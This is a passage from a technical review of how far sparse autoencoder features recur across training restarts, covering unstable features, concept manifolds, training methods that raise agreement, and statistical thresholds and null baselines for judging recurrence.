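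The guarantee becomes exact only as the error goes to zero, and current SAEs are far from that. The TopK SAEs on Pythia had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations of length 1, so a typical $e$ is about 0.41. With $\delta = 0.5$, the bound above allows two codes to differ by 1.15, more than the length of the activation. The theory identifies what can go wrong, but it cannot yet predict how much two real SAEs will agree.

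### What unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by removing them. They set the strengths of $N$ random stable features to zero and, separately, those of $4N$ random unstable ones, using more because unstable features are rarely active. Removing the unstable features still barely changed the explained variance, while removing the stable ones lowered it much more. They found the same pattern when they put the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

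These results are averages over all tokens. An unstable feature is active on about one token in 550, so it could matter a great deal on those tokens and still hardly affect the average.

Gerasimov and colleagues also had a language model describe the text that activates each feature. Unstable features mostly responded to spelling, such as words starting with "wr". Stable ones more often responded to how words are used, such as phrases that express purpose, like "so as to". The table gives the share of descriptions containing certain words, grouped by how often the feature recurred. It includes a feature only if its description predicted the feature's activity with more than 70% accuracy.

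| Recurrence rate | Features | "substring" | "starting" | "phrase" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,020 | 38.9% | 27.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.05–0.10 | 220 | 20.9% | 8.2% | 20.5% |
| 0.90–0.95 | 1,053 | 12.1% | 5.0% | 31.3% |
| 0.95 or above | 6,547 | 11.3% | 5.2% | 32.0% |

The largest change is between the first two rows, so features that almost never recur are a fairly distinct group. Features that recur in only 5–10% of runs already look more like the stable ones.

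Although unstable features rarely recur individually, they occupy similar parts of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of one run's unstable features accurately described the unstable features of other runs. Unstable features also spread over fewer dimensions than stable ones. Their effective rank, which equals $n$ for features spread evenly over $n$ perpendicular directions, was about 500 in the 768-dimensional activation space, compared with about 620 for a set of stable features of the same size.

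A subspace this large overlaps heavily with any other by chance, since a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the variance of any set of vectors in 768 dimensions. In a more convincing test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on one run to recognize unstable features from their decoder vectors, then applied it to another run. Its F1 score, which balances missed features against false alarms, was about 0.7 in both runs. Labelling every feature as unstable would score only about 0.2.

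### Twenty features in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues built a simulation to test whether a shared subspace can make features unstable. They created 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features, each with a strength of 1. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the 20 features violate the spark condition, and many different combinations of them produce the same point.

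TopK SAEs trained from several seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly in every run. The features for the plane had a recurrence rate of only about 0.25 and matched the true ones poorly. As a group, however, they spanned fewer dimensions than the general features. The subspaces they spanned in different runs were also clearly more similar than random ones, so the SAEs had found the region even though they did not recover the individual features.

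Different choices of direction within the plane cannot fully explain the low recurrence rate, because a feature would probably match at least one of 20 others in the same plane. Directions within 45.6° on either side of a feature have a cosine of at least 0.7 with it, and they cover a quarter of the plane. The table gives the chance that a random direction has a match among 20 other random directions in the same subspace.

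| Dimensions of the subspace | Chance of a match at 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 15% |

If every run had placed 20 features in the plane, nearly all of them would have recurred at this cut-off. The runs must have placed very few features there, or many of the learned features must have pointed partly out of the plane. The real unstable features in GPT-2 spread over hundreds of dimensions, where differences in direction between runs could easily leave a feature without a match.

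The simulated data also contained enough information to locate the true features. If the eight features in each data point are drawn evenly, about a third of the points contain exactly one feature from the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues selected points on which one unstable feature was active, subtracted the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{h}$ from the data point $h$, and added back the unstable feature's contribution $\hat{g}$. If the SAE has represented the general features correctly, what remains is close to the true feature $g$:

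$$h - \hat{h} + \hat{g} \approx g$$

They grouped these vectors with k-means and replaced the unstable decoder vectors with the 20 cluster centres, which were much closer to the true features. But retraining the encoder with the new vectors held fixed did not improve reconstruction. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore does little to push an SAE toward the true features, even when they can be recovered from the data. The procedure is not a practical remedy because it requires knowing how many features the plane contains.

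### Curved concepts

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why real features might share a subspace. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed only in one concept, such as the day of the week, the temperature or a colour. The activations lay on smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. The days of the week formed a loop. Moving an activation from Wednesday towards Thursday smoothly changed the model's predictions, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

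An SAE can represent such a shape in several ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small group of features spans the whole subspace, and every feature in the group is active at every point. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve. In dilution, many redundant features overlap, and no small group accounts for the shape. Because several sets of features can describe the same curve equally well, Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds should be expected to find different sets.

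Suppose that hues form an evenly filled circle, and one run covers it with six features centred on red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. Another run could rotate all six by 30°, centring them on orange and other in-between hues. Both sets fit equally well. Each feature has a cosine of 0.87 with its nearest neighbours in the other set, so all of them would count as recurring at a cut-off of 0.7. For a simple loop, this ambiguity therefore changes what the features mean more than it changes the recurrence rate. It could leave features unmatched if the concept spans more dimensions, or if one run captures the whole shape and another splits it into pieces.

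Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Llama. They trained SAEs of five architectures and analysed the ones that explained more than 85% of the variance. Rebuilding a concept took far more features than it had dimensions. When the concept was the calendar year, some features responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. These experiments show that SAEs split concepts into pieces, but they compared architectures, not seeds, so we cannot tell from them how much of the disagreement between restarts comes from this splitting.

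Comparing decoder vectors was a poor way to identify features that belonged to the same concept, because features on opposite sides of a loop point in opposite directions. In a small test with three features for each of three concepts, measures based on which features were active together recovered the groups better. To find out whether a concept recurs, an analyst may therefore need to compare groups of features by their activity.

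Some theory supports treating groups of features as the unit. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, prove that data can determine certain groups of hidden variables without determining each variable. For example, the data can separate the variables that influence two observations from those that influence only one. The proof assumes a smooth function that can be inverted to recover the hidden variables, so it does not directly cover SAEs with many more features than dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly suggests that broad clusters of related features may be more consistent than single features.

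### Features that split and combine

The features an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2. They added single features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Features with no neighbour above a cosine similarity of 0.7 in the smaller SAE tended to lower the error, so they supplied information the smaller SAE had missed. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no such neighbour in the 768-feature SAE. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

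Other features in the larger SAEs represented the same information as features in the smaller ones but divided it differently. Some were narrower versions of a broad feature, which researchers call feature splitting. Others combined several features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with circles, squares and triangles that are red, green or blue. A small SAE can learn one feature for each colour and one for each shape, and use two features for each object. A larger one can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use only one. A sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, although they add no information.

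Suppose an SAE has room for seven features. It could learn the six basic ones and a single combination. If all nine combinations are equally common, they are equally good choices, so each would appear in about one run in nine, while the basic features would appear in every run. A nearest-neighbour comparison could hide this difference. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular, "blue square" lies at 45° to both, and its cosine with either is 0.707, just enough to count as a match.

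Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations in a real SAE with 49,152 features. They trained a second SAE on its decoder vectors, which described each feature as a sum of about four more basic ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people and German. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors, so many features were not simply sums of these parts.

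These experiments changed the dictionary's size, not its seed. Paulo and Belrose considered feature absorption as a related explanation for disagreement between seeds. In absorption, a specific feature, such as one for the word "lion", can take over cases that a general feature, such as "starts with L", should also cover. They doubt that this is the main cause, because absorption increases with longer training, whereas disagreement between seeds decreases. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the standard test for it may not work well on the part of the model they studied.

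### Interpretable features found in only one run

Some features that appear in only one run seem meaningful, so missing them may matter. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe every feature in two SAEs trained with different seeds, then scored each description by how well it predicted whether the feature was active in each of 200 passages, half of which activated it. The average score was 0.72. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored high.

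One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine of 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example because the two scores were far apart, so it is not typical, but it shows that a single run can miss a feature that a person would find meaningful. Results from Gerasimov and colleagues support this, since well over half of the unstable features they studied had descriptions more than 70% accurate.

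A good description of a feature does not show that the model uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, and some of the resulting features had high description scores. A feature that responds to words starting with "wr" may be easy to describe only because the spelling pattern is visible in the text.

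### What each cause implies

If training is the cause, better optimization should make the features recur. Longer training makes only some of them recur, and the plane simulation suggests that the objective may need to change.

If runs divide the same structure differently, the feature is the wrong unit of description. An analyst can still report the subspace or group of features if it recurs more than random subspaces of the same size. Giving each feature in the group its own meaning would be a mistake, because another run would support different meanings.

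A feature may also be real but missing from other runs because their dictionaries were too small to include it. The test that Leask and colleagues used to compare SAEs of different sizes could check this between seeds. If adding a non-recurring feature from run A to run B lowers B's reconstruction error, B had missed some information. If it raises the error, B probably already represents the same information in another way. Adding the Supreme Court citation feature to the other SAE would show which is the case.

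The case for rejecting the method is strongest when neither the features nor their groups recur. The SAEs trained on the random GPT-2 came closest to this, since most of their features were unstable over a wide range of cut-offs. On the trained GPT-2, the same procedure found thousands of features that recurred in nearly every run. Disagreement between runs on the trained model is a reason to doubt particular features, but it is weak evidence that SAEs do not apply.

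## Training methods that make restarts agree

Several training methods make SAEs learn more similar features across seeds. Some restrict the dictionaries that an SAE can learn, and others combine several runs. Higher agreement helps researchers reproduce results. But a training method can also raise agreement by making the same arbitrary choice in every run, in which case agreement no longer shows that the data determine the features.

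### Restricting the dictionary

An ordinary SAE feature can point anywhere in activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tie features to the data instead. They use k-means to summarize the activations by 32,000 centroids, which stay fixed during training. The dictionary is then

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

where each row of $C$ is a centroid. The weights in each row of $W$ are non-negative and add up to 1, so every row of $WC$ is a weighted average of centroids. The correction $\Lambda$ lets a feature move a limited distance away from that average.

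Fel and colleagues trained four SAEs with different seeds on DINOv2, a vision model. The mean similarity between matched features was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK SAEs. Explained variance fell only slightly, from 89.5% to 89.3%.

The baseline's agreement may have been unusually low, though. Nelson and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.836 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2, with 40 of 4,096 features active. The archetypal experiment used a dictionary of 2,000 features at 90% sparsity, which implies about 200 were active, and TopK runs tend to agree less when more features are active. Archetypal SAEs may also lose more reconstruction quality on language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried them on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

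Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, restrict the dictionary by giving its features a fixed order. Their loss adds up the errors of many partial reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p_\ell \, \|h - \hat{h}_\ell\|^2$$

$\hat{h}_\ell$ is the reconstruction that uses only the first $\ell$ features, and $p_\ell$ is its weight. The first feature affects every term and the last affects only one, so training tends to put the most useful features first. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, do the same with only a few dictionary sizes.

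A fixed feature order cannot by itself raise an agreement score, because matching features across restarts already undoes any reordering. But an ordered loss can also determine which combinations of features the model learns. Training a linear autoencoder with fewer features than dimensions normally determines only the subspace its features span. If the features must be perpendicular, the ordered loss selects the principal components within that subspace.

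Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, using ten seeds:

| SAE | Agreement | Recovery | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.0257 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.0073 |

As in the topic-model simulations, the TopK runs resembled each other more than they resembled the truth, a sign of shared errors. The ordered runs resembled the truth more than each other, which is consistent with independent errors. If two learned features each have a cosine of 0.814 with the true feature and their errors point in unrelated directions, their cosine with each other is about $0.814^2 = 0.66$. Agreement between runs therefore understated how much the ordered loss had helped.

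Ordered SAEs did not improve consistency in every experiment. In a second simulation, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, they were about as consistent as TopK SAEs and reconstructed the data less well. On Gemma-2-2B, Wang and colleagues found that the early features of ordered SAEs agreed better across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the late features agreed worse, so average agreement was lower. Reconstruction was also slightly worse.

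### Changing the codes

Nelson and colleagues built their identifiable SAE by making three changes to a TopK SAE. They allow negative strengths, so one feature can represent both a direction and its opposite. They also penalize overlap between features that are likely to be active together, following their theory that nearly perpendicular features make codes easier to determine. For a set $S$ of features with length 1, the penalty is

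$$R(S) = \frac{\text{tr}(G_S^2)}{|S|} - 1$$

where $G_S$ is the table of cosines between the features and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For two features with cosine $c$, the penalty is $c^2$, so it is 0.90 for a cosine of 0.95 and only 0.04 for a cosine of 0.2. Finally, one version of the model replaces the usual encoder with one that refines the code in five steps.

The table adds these changes one at a time. The last column is the average Jaccard index between the sets of features that two runs activate on the same input.

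| Model | Error, simulated | Agreement, simulated | Error, Pythia-160M | Agreement, Pythia-160M | Shared active features, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| + negative strengths | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| + overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| + multistep encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

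On Pythia, negative strengths accounted for the whole gain in agreement but increased reconstruction error by about 7%. The overlap penalty reversed part of this gain. The multistep encoder solved the simulated problem almost perfectly, but on Pythia it produced the lowest error and the lowest agreement. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the remaining obstacle.

The simulation favours these changes because half of its true strengths are negative, which a standard TopK SAE cannot represent directly.

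### Combining several runs

An earlier approach trains several SAEs side by side to learn similar features. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, add a penalty that shrinks as the mean maximum cosine between the SAEs rises. They also give an SAE new random weights if too many of its features are inactive early in training.

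The reported reconstruction loss on GPT-2 Small was up to 21% lower after a short training run of 2 million tokens. In a simulation with two SAEs, using new random weights without the similarity penalty came within 2.4% of the full method's loss, so the penalty seems to have contributed little there.

Marks and colleagues based the penalty on a finding from SAEs they had trained separately. In simulated data with 512 true features, features that were more similar across two SAEs also tended to be more similar to true features, with a correlation of 0.625. However, some runs contained about 15 features that closely matched features in the other SAE but resembled no true feature. Rewarding similarity cannot separate such shared mistakes from real features. The full method removed this group. The new random weights probably helped, since they reliably made the group smaller when used alone.

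Gerasimov and colleagues train the runs independently and combine them only afterwards. They go through the features of all the runs and add each one to a pool unless its cosine similarity with a feature already there is 0.7 or more. They then calculate how often each pooled feature recurs, use the 16,384 most frequent as the starting dictionary of a new SAE, and train that SAE briefly on about 2 million tokens.

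The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Starting from the least recurrent features instead gave a worse result than a randomly initialized SAE with the same brief training. They conclude that stability and reconstruction need not conflict, but limit this conclusion to pooling, which requires training several SAEs first. The brief training also lowered the recurrence rates of some selected features, so reconstruction evidently benefits from some directions that recur less often.

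### Shared starting points

Two runs with the same data, settings and seed perform the same calculation, so they agree perfectly even on pure noise. Their agreement is therefore not evidence about the data.

A shared seed is harder to notice when something else differs between the runs. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between Gemma Scope SAEs on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose think these matches probably depend on the SAEs' shared seed.

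If two SAEs have the same shape and seed, feature 500 starts as the same vector in both. Suppose that after training, each final vector still has a cosine of 0.9 with the starting vector. Even if the two moved in unrelated directions, their cosine with each other would be about 0.81, enough to pass the usual cut-off of 0.7.

Something like this may have happened when Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M with two text collections. With a shared seed, the mean similarity across collections reached 0.8 and the features appeared in almost the same order. Agreement was lower with different seeds. They suspect that the late features barely moved during training, and a comparison with the initial weights supports this.

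Archetypal SAEs may also start from the same point in every run. In the published code, $W$ begins as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so each feature starts at the centroid with the same index. If all the runs use the same centroids, their dictionaries are identical before training, whatever the seed. Fel and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the centroids for each run.

Their stability theorem does not rule out this explanation. It bounds the difference between the dictionaries from two runs on the same data by $2\sqrt{k}\,\|A\|$, where $k$ is the number of features and $\|A\|$ is the overall size of the data matrix. If each activation has length 1, then $\|A\|$ is at least 1, and any two archetypal dictionaries differ by at most $2\sqrt{k}$ anyway. The theorem therefore does not guarantee any agreement between restarts.

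### Removing an ambiguity or breaking a tie

When k-means divides the four corners of a square into two clusters, a rule that always prefers the left–right split would make every run agree, even though the top–bottom split fits the data equally well. For the corners of a wide rectangle, better starting centres also make every run choose left–right, but this agreement is informative because the top–bottom split fits worse.

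Changes to SAE training can make restarts agree with or without making the features more correct. If a language model uses both senses of a direction for one concept, allowing negative strengths removes a real ambiguity, because the SAE no longer needs two features to represent that concept. But if the two senses represent unrelated concepts, the same change merges them. An ordered loss helps if the true features differ in how much they contribute to reconstruction. In the example of hues on a circle, however, fixing where the first feature goes would only stop the set from rotating between runs, without making the chosen hues more correct than the others.

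A small reconstruction loss does not settle which case applies. Archetypal and TopK SAEs explain almost the same variance on DINOv2, yet TopK runs differ greatly from one another. Many different dictionaries therefore reconstruct about equally well, and the archetypal constraint selects some of them. Fel and colleagues prefer these because features close to real activations are less likely to point in directions the model never uses. That assumption is reasonable, but it is built into every archetypal run, so agreement between those runs cannot test it.

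Pooling interferes less with the restart test because the original runs are independent and their recurrence rates remain available. The analyst can report how much the runs disagreed before combining them, or before choosing one, as LDAPrototype does when it picks the most typical of many topic models.

### Checks that do not depend on agreement

Each remedy needs a test that its own rule doesn't guarantee it will pass. For archetypal SAEs, an analyst could compute new centroids from a different sample for each run and randomize the starting weights. The agreement score also needs a null baseline, because even unrelated archetypal features will tend to resemble each other more than unrelated TopK features do. A single direction accounts for about 17% of the total squared length of the archetypal features, compared with 0.7% for TopK.

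Fel and colleagues did test recovery, using collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. They gave each SAE as many features as there were objects in the set and measured how accurately the best single feature indicated whether an object was present. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 0.94 for the archetypal SAE and 0.81 for TopK. With 20 equally common objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the improvement is larger than it looks. This is better evidence for the constraint than the agreement score, although the number of objects in real activations is unknown.

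In another test, they compared features with the directions that image classifiers use to identify each class. On ResNet50 with 32,000 features, the average best cosine similarity was about 0.61 for archetypal SAEs and 0.31 for TopK. This test probably favours archetypal features, since averages of activations from one class tend to point in that class's direction.

Ordered SAEs need simulations in which all features are equally common, and a comparison between the trained features and their starting vectors. For jointly trained SAEs, the natural control is another SAE trained alone from a new seed. If the features that the jointly trained SAEs share do not recur in the control, the penalty probably created the agreement.

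The identifiable SAE needs to be tested on simulations with only positive strengths, where allowing negative ones gives it no built-in advantage. Nelson and colleagues also used SAEBench, a set of tasks that do not reward agreement. The SAE with negative strengths agreed best across seeds on Pythia, but it did slightly worse than TopK at detecting known concepts (0.906 compared with 0.909) and clearly worse at removing misleading cues from a classifier (0.330 compared with 0.381). They note that the second task may favour TopK because the task sets features to zero, and zero more clearly means "absent" when strengths cannot be negative. Even so, greater agreement did not make the features more useful on these tasks.

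For pooled dictionaries, the analyst should measure recurrence in runs that were not used to select the features. With only four source runs, a feature with a 50% chance of recurring in each other run will appear in all three 12.5% of the time, and selection favours such lucky features. A stricter test would build two dictionaries from separate pools and compare them. On SAEBench, the pooled dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues built was slightly better than a standard TopK SAE at detecting concepts (0.673 compared with 0.656) and had more accurate feature descriptions (0.850 compared with 0.818). It was slightly worse at removing misleading cues (0.258 compared with 0.269) and at changing one concept without affecting others (0.090 compared with 0.107).

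## Setting the thresholds and the number of restarts

Whether a component counts as recurring depends on three numbers the analyst chooses: how similar two components must be to match, what share of the other runs must contain a match, and how many runs there are. Gerasimov and colleagues chose a cosine of 0.7, a recurrence rate of 95% for stable features, and 96 SAEs. They note that the exact size and membership of the stable and unstable groups depend on the first two choices.

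### The cosine cut-off of 0.7

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. When two unit vectors have this cosine, 49% of each one's squared length lies along the other, so a match can leave slightly more than half of a feature's squared length unaccounted for.

SAE researchers have mostly borrowed the 0.7 threshold from each other. Gerasimov and colleagues took it from Leask and colleagues, and Jedryszek and Crook took it from Paulo and Belrose. Leask and colleagues chose it after an exploratory analysis, to identify features of a larger SAE that a smaller one had missed, which is a different task from recognizing the same feature in two runs. They used 0.7 only for SAEs on GPT-2, and chose 0.4, or about 66 degrees, for the Gemma Scope SAEs.

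A cut-off matters least when few features lie near it. Jedryszek and Crook treat a feature as live if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.1. Almost all their features had cosines well above or well below this value, so moving the cut-off slightly made little difference. The matched similarities that Paulo and Belrose measured also had two peaks, but the 0.7 cut-off does not clearly separate them. Features that had the same partner in both the encoder and decoder matchings had an average similarity of 0.72, so many of them must lie near or below the cut-off.

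Paulo and Belrose give examples of matched feature pairs at several levels of similarity. At 0.75, both features responded to percent signs. At 0.44, one responded to abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations, and the other to punctuation marks. Some of this contrast comes from how Paulo and Belrose selected the pairs. Above 0.7 they picked pairs in which both features had good descriptions, and below it pairs in which one description was good and the other poor. The examples are therefore weaker evidence for a cut-off between 0.44 and 0.75 than they seem.

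A geometric argument supports a cut-off of about 0.7. If all the features in run B were perpendicular, their squared cosines with a feature from run A would add up to at most 1. At most one cosine could then exceed $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.707$, so any match above that value would be unique. SAE dictionaries usually have more features than dimensions, so their features cannot all be perpendicular and the argument holds only approximately. A unique match can also pair features with different meanings. In the earlier example of hues on a circle, red and orange had a cosine of 0.87, so an analyst who needs to distinguish them needs a cut-off above that.

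Gerasimov and colleagues varied the cut-off for several kinds of SAE on GPT-2. Raising it lowered the share of stable features and increased the share of unstable ones for every kind, but the ranking of the architectures stayed the same. Comparisons between methods may therefore be fairly robust to the cut-off, but a statement such as "half the features are stable" depends on the cut-off used.

### How similar unrelated features are

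Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2's activations, are almost perpendicular. Even the best match among 16,384 random directions has a low cosine. Its average is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 16{,}384}{768}} \approx 0.16$$

and the typical value is about 0.14. A match at 0.7 is therefore not a coincidence between random directions.

But learned features are not random directions, because the activations they reconstruct fill the space unevenly. The table gives the typical best match among 16,384 random directions that lie in a smaller subspace.

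| Dimensions of the subspace | Typical best match |
|---|---|
| 768 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.75 |

Features confined to about 24 dimensions or fewer would usually pass the cut-off by chance. The unstable features in GPT-2 spread over about 500 dimensions, so chance matches should be rare there. Small groups of related features could still produce them.

Low similarity can also be misleading. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) trained SAEs with 512 features on 128-unit layers of physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to solve a differential equation. They used three seeds for each network. The mean cosine between matched decoder vectors was 0.265 to 0.270, compared with 0.255 for two random dictionaries, so by this measure almost nothing recurred. But the maps of where each feature was active in space and time had an average correlation of 0.81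 to 0.86 with the best-matching maps from another seed.

Patil and colleagues explain that the layer's activity varied along only a few effective dimensions, so many sets of directions could produce the same feature strengths. They conclude that analysts should interpret these features through their activity. However, they compared the directions with a random baseline but not the activity. With 512 smooth maps to choose from, a fairly high correlation could arise by chance.

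### How many restarts show that a feature is rare or common

Suppose a feature has a true recurrence rate of $p$, meaning that a new run contains a match with probability $p$. The chance that it has no match in $N$ other runs is $(1-p)^N$. The highest rate that is still compatible with finding no match, at the 95% confidence level, is

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

If a feature is missing from four other runs, this bound is 53%, so the feature could still appear in more than half of future runs. If it is missing from 95 runs, the bound is 3%.

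The same formula also gives a lower bound on the recurrence rate, which is $1 - p_{max}$ for a feature that matches in all $N$ runs. Showing that a rate is above 95% takes 59 runs if the feature matches in all of them, and 93 if it misses in one.

Under these bounds, each feature that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of nine runs could still recur up to 31% of the time, so one cannot call a particular feature unique to its run. In the experiment with 96 runs, a feature with 91 matches counted as stable, but its true rate could be as low as 91%. Only features with 94 or 95 matches demonstrably have rates above 95%.

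The number of runs also affects which features count as stable. For their comparison of GPT-2's layers, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 21 SAEs per layer, so a stable feature needed matches in at least 19 of the other 20 runs. A feature with a true match rate of 90% would pass that test 39% of the time, but would pass the test with 95 other runs only 3% of the time. The share of stable features is therefore not directly comparable between studies with different numbers of runs, even if they use the same percentage thresholds.

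Estimating the average share of matched features takes far fewer runs than judging a single feature. One pair of runs with 16,384 features gives 16,384 results, so the estimate should be fairly precise. But the features in a run influence each other during training, so the analyst should repeat the comparison with a few more pairs to see how much the share varies.

Fewer restarts may also be enough if the aim is only to find the best solution. Haslbeck and Wulff (2016) restarted k-means ten times on each data set in the simulations for *Estimating the Number of Clusters via Normalized Cluster Instability*. Ten restarts have at least a 95% chance of finding the best solution if a single run finds it at least 26% of the time. If a single run finds it only 10% of the time, the same chance requires 29 restarts.

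### Testing thousands of features at once

A 95% bound is wrong up to 5% of the time, so applying it to every feature in a dictionary can produce many errors. If all 16,384 features had a true recurrence rate of 50%, about 1,024 of them would still be missing from all four other runs by chance, and an analyst could wrongly report them as seed-specific.

The same happens with features that seem to recur reliably. If every feature had a true match rate of exactly 95%, about 795 of the 16,384 would match in all 59 runs. Keeping the chance of any such error in the dictionary below 5% would require 248 matches in 248 runs. The next table shows how the upper bound on the match rate for a feature with no matches changes when it has to hold for all 16,384 features at once.

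| Other runs, none with a match | Bound for one feature chosen in advance | Bound for all 16,384 features |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 96% |
| 8 | 31% | 80% |
| 19 | 15% | 49% |
| 59 | 5% | 19% |
| 95 | 3% | 13% |

The middle column applies if the analyst picked the feature before looking at the results, for instance because an experiment depended on it. The last column applies if the analyst searched the dictionary for features that never recur. It is strict because it allows no errors. An analyst who can tolerate some could instead limit the expected share of wrong results among the reported features, which requires fewer runs.

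These calculations assume that the runs are independent and use the same training recipe. A feature that recurs in 95 runs with one architecture may be absent with another.

### Null baselines in clustering

Restarts and binomial bounds can show that a component recurs, but not how often it would recur in data with no structure. Clustering researchers therefore divide instability by a null baseline, and von Luxburg describes several ways to construct one.

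One baseline comes from clustering artificial data that have no groups, such as points spread evenly over the same region as the real data. A more practical one comes from clustering the real data after shuffling the values of each variable separately among the points. Shuffling preserves the distribution of each variable but breaks the relationships between variables. It does not always remove the groups, though. If the data form four equal groups at the corners of a square, shuffling the horizontal and vertical positions separately produces four groups at the same corners. The baseline is then as stable as the real data at $K = 4$, so the comparison does not favor $K = 4$ even though it is correct.

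Another option is to keep the real clusterings but randomly shuffle their labels among the points. This preserves the cluster sizes, but any agreement between two runs is then due to chance. With two equal clusters, random labels disagree on about half the points after the best relabelling, and with ten equal clusters they disagree on nearly 90%. An observed instability of 0.2 is therefore about 40% of the chance level for $K = 2$ but about 22% for $K = 10$.

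Instead of dividing, the analyst can test whether the clusterings are significantly more stable than those of the null data, and choose the $K$ with the most significant result. Von Luxburg knew of no convincing study comparing these approaches. In her experience, which she calls unsystematic, normalization often had no effect.

Haslbeck and Wulff show a case where it had a large effect. They measured instability as 1 minus the Rand index, which is the share of pairs of points on which two clusterings disagree. If a random pair falls in the same cluster with probability $q$ in both clusterings, two unrelated clusterings disagree on a share

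$$d_{chance} = 2q(1-q)$$

of the pairs. With $K$ equal clusters, $q$ is about $1/K$, so chance disagreement is 0.50 for two clusters, 0.18 for ten and 0.04 for fifty. Instability therefore shrinks as $K$ grows, simply because most pairs are apart in any clustering with many clusters. With the minimal matching distance the bias runs the other way, since random labels disagree more as $K$ grows. The right correction depends on the score.

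Haslbeck and Wulff measured the disagreement between k-means clusterings of two bootstrap samples, either on all the original points or only on those in both samples. In one of their examples with three groups, the uncorrected score had a low point at $K = 3$ but fell below that level from about $K = 23$. To correct the score, they divided the observed disagreement by the level expected by chance for the actual cluster sizes. They tested this correction on 100 simulated data sets of each of four kinds, with $K$ from 2 to 50.

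| True groups | All points: right $K$ before and after correction | Shared points: right $K$ before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 round | 68, then 100 | 43, then 100 |
| 7 round | 0, then 87 | 0, then 91 |
| 3 elongated | 100, then 100 | 100, then 100 |
| 7 elongated | 0, then 38 | 0, then 47 |

Before the correction, every wrong answer was 20 clusters or more. An analyst who tried only small values of $K$ might never have noticed the problem, which may be one reason normalization sometimes seems to make no difference. A mixture of Gaussians with a standard penalty for extra clusters still did better than the corrected scores, finding the right $K$ in at least 99 of the 100 data sets of each kind.

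### Sparse autoencoders on a random network

For SAEs, a natural null baseline is a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation and then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text activated the feature.

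On the largest model, the explanations scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained network, but the gap was wider for small models. As another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random input vector each time it appeared, and the scores dropped almost to chance. A random network evidently needs only consistent inputs to produce features that are easy to explain. If "lion" always enters as the same vector, an SAE can learn a feature for "lion" even though the network has learned nothing about lions.

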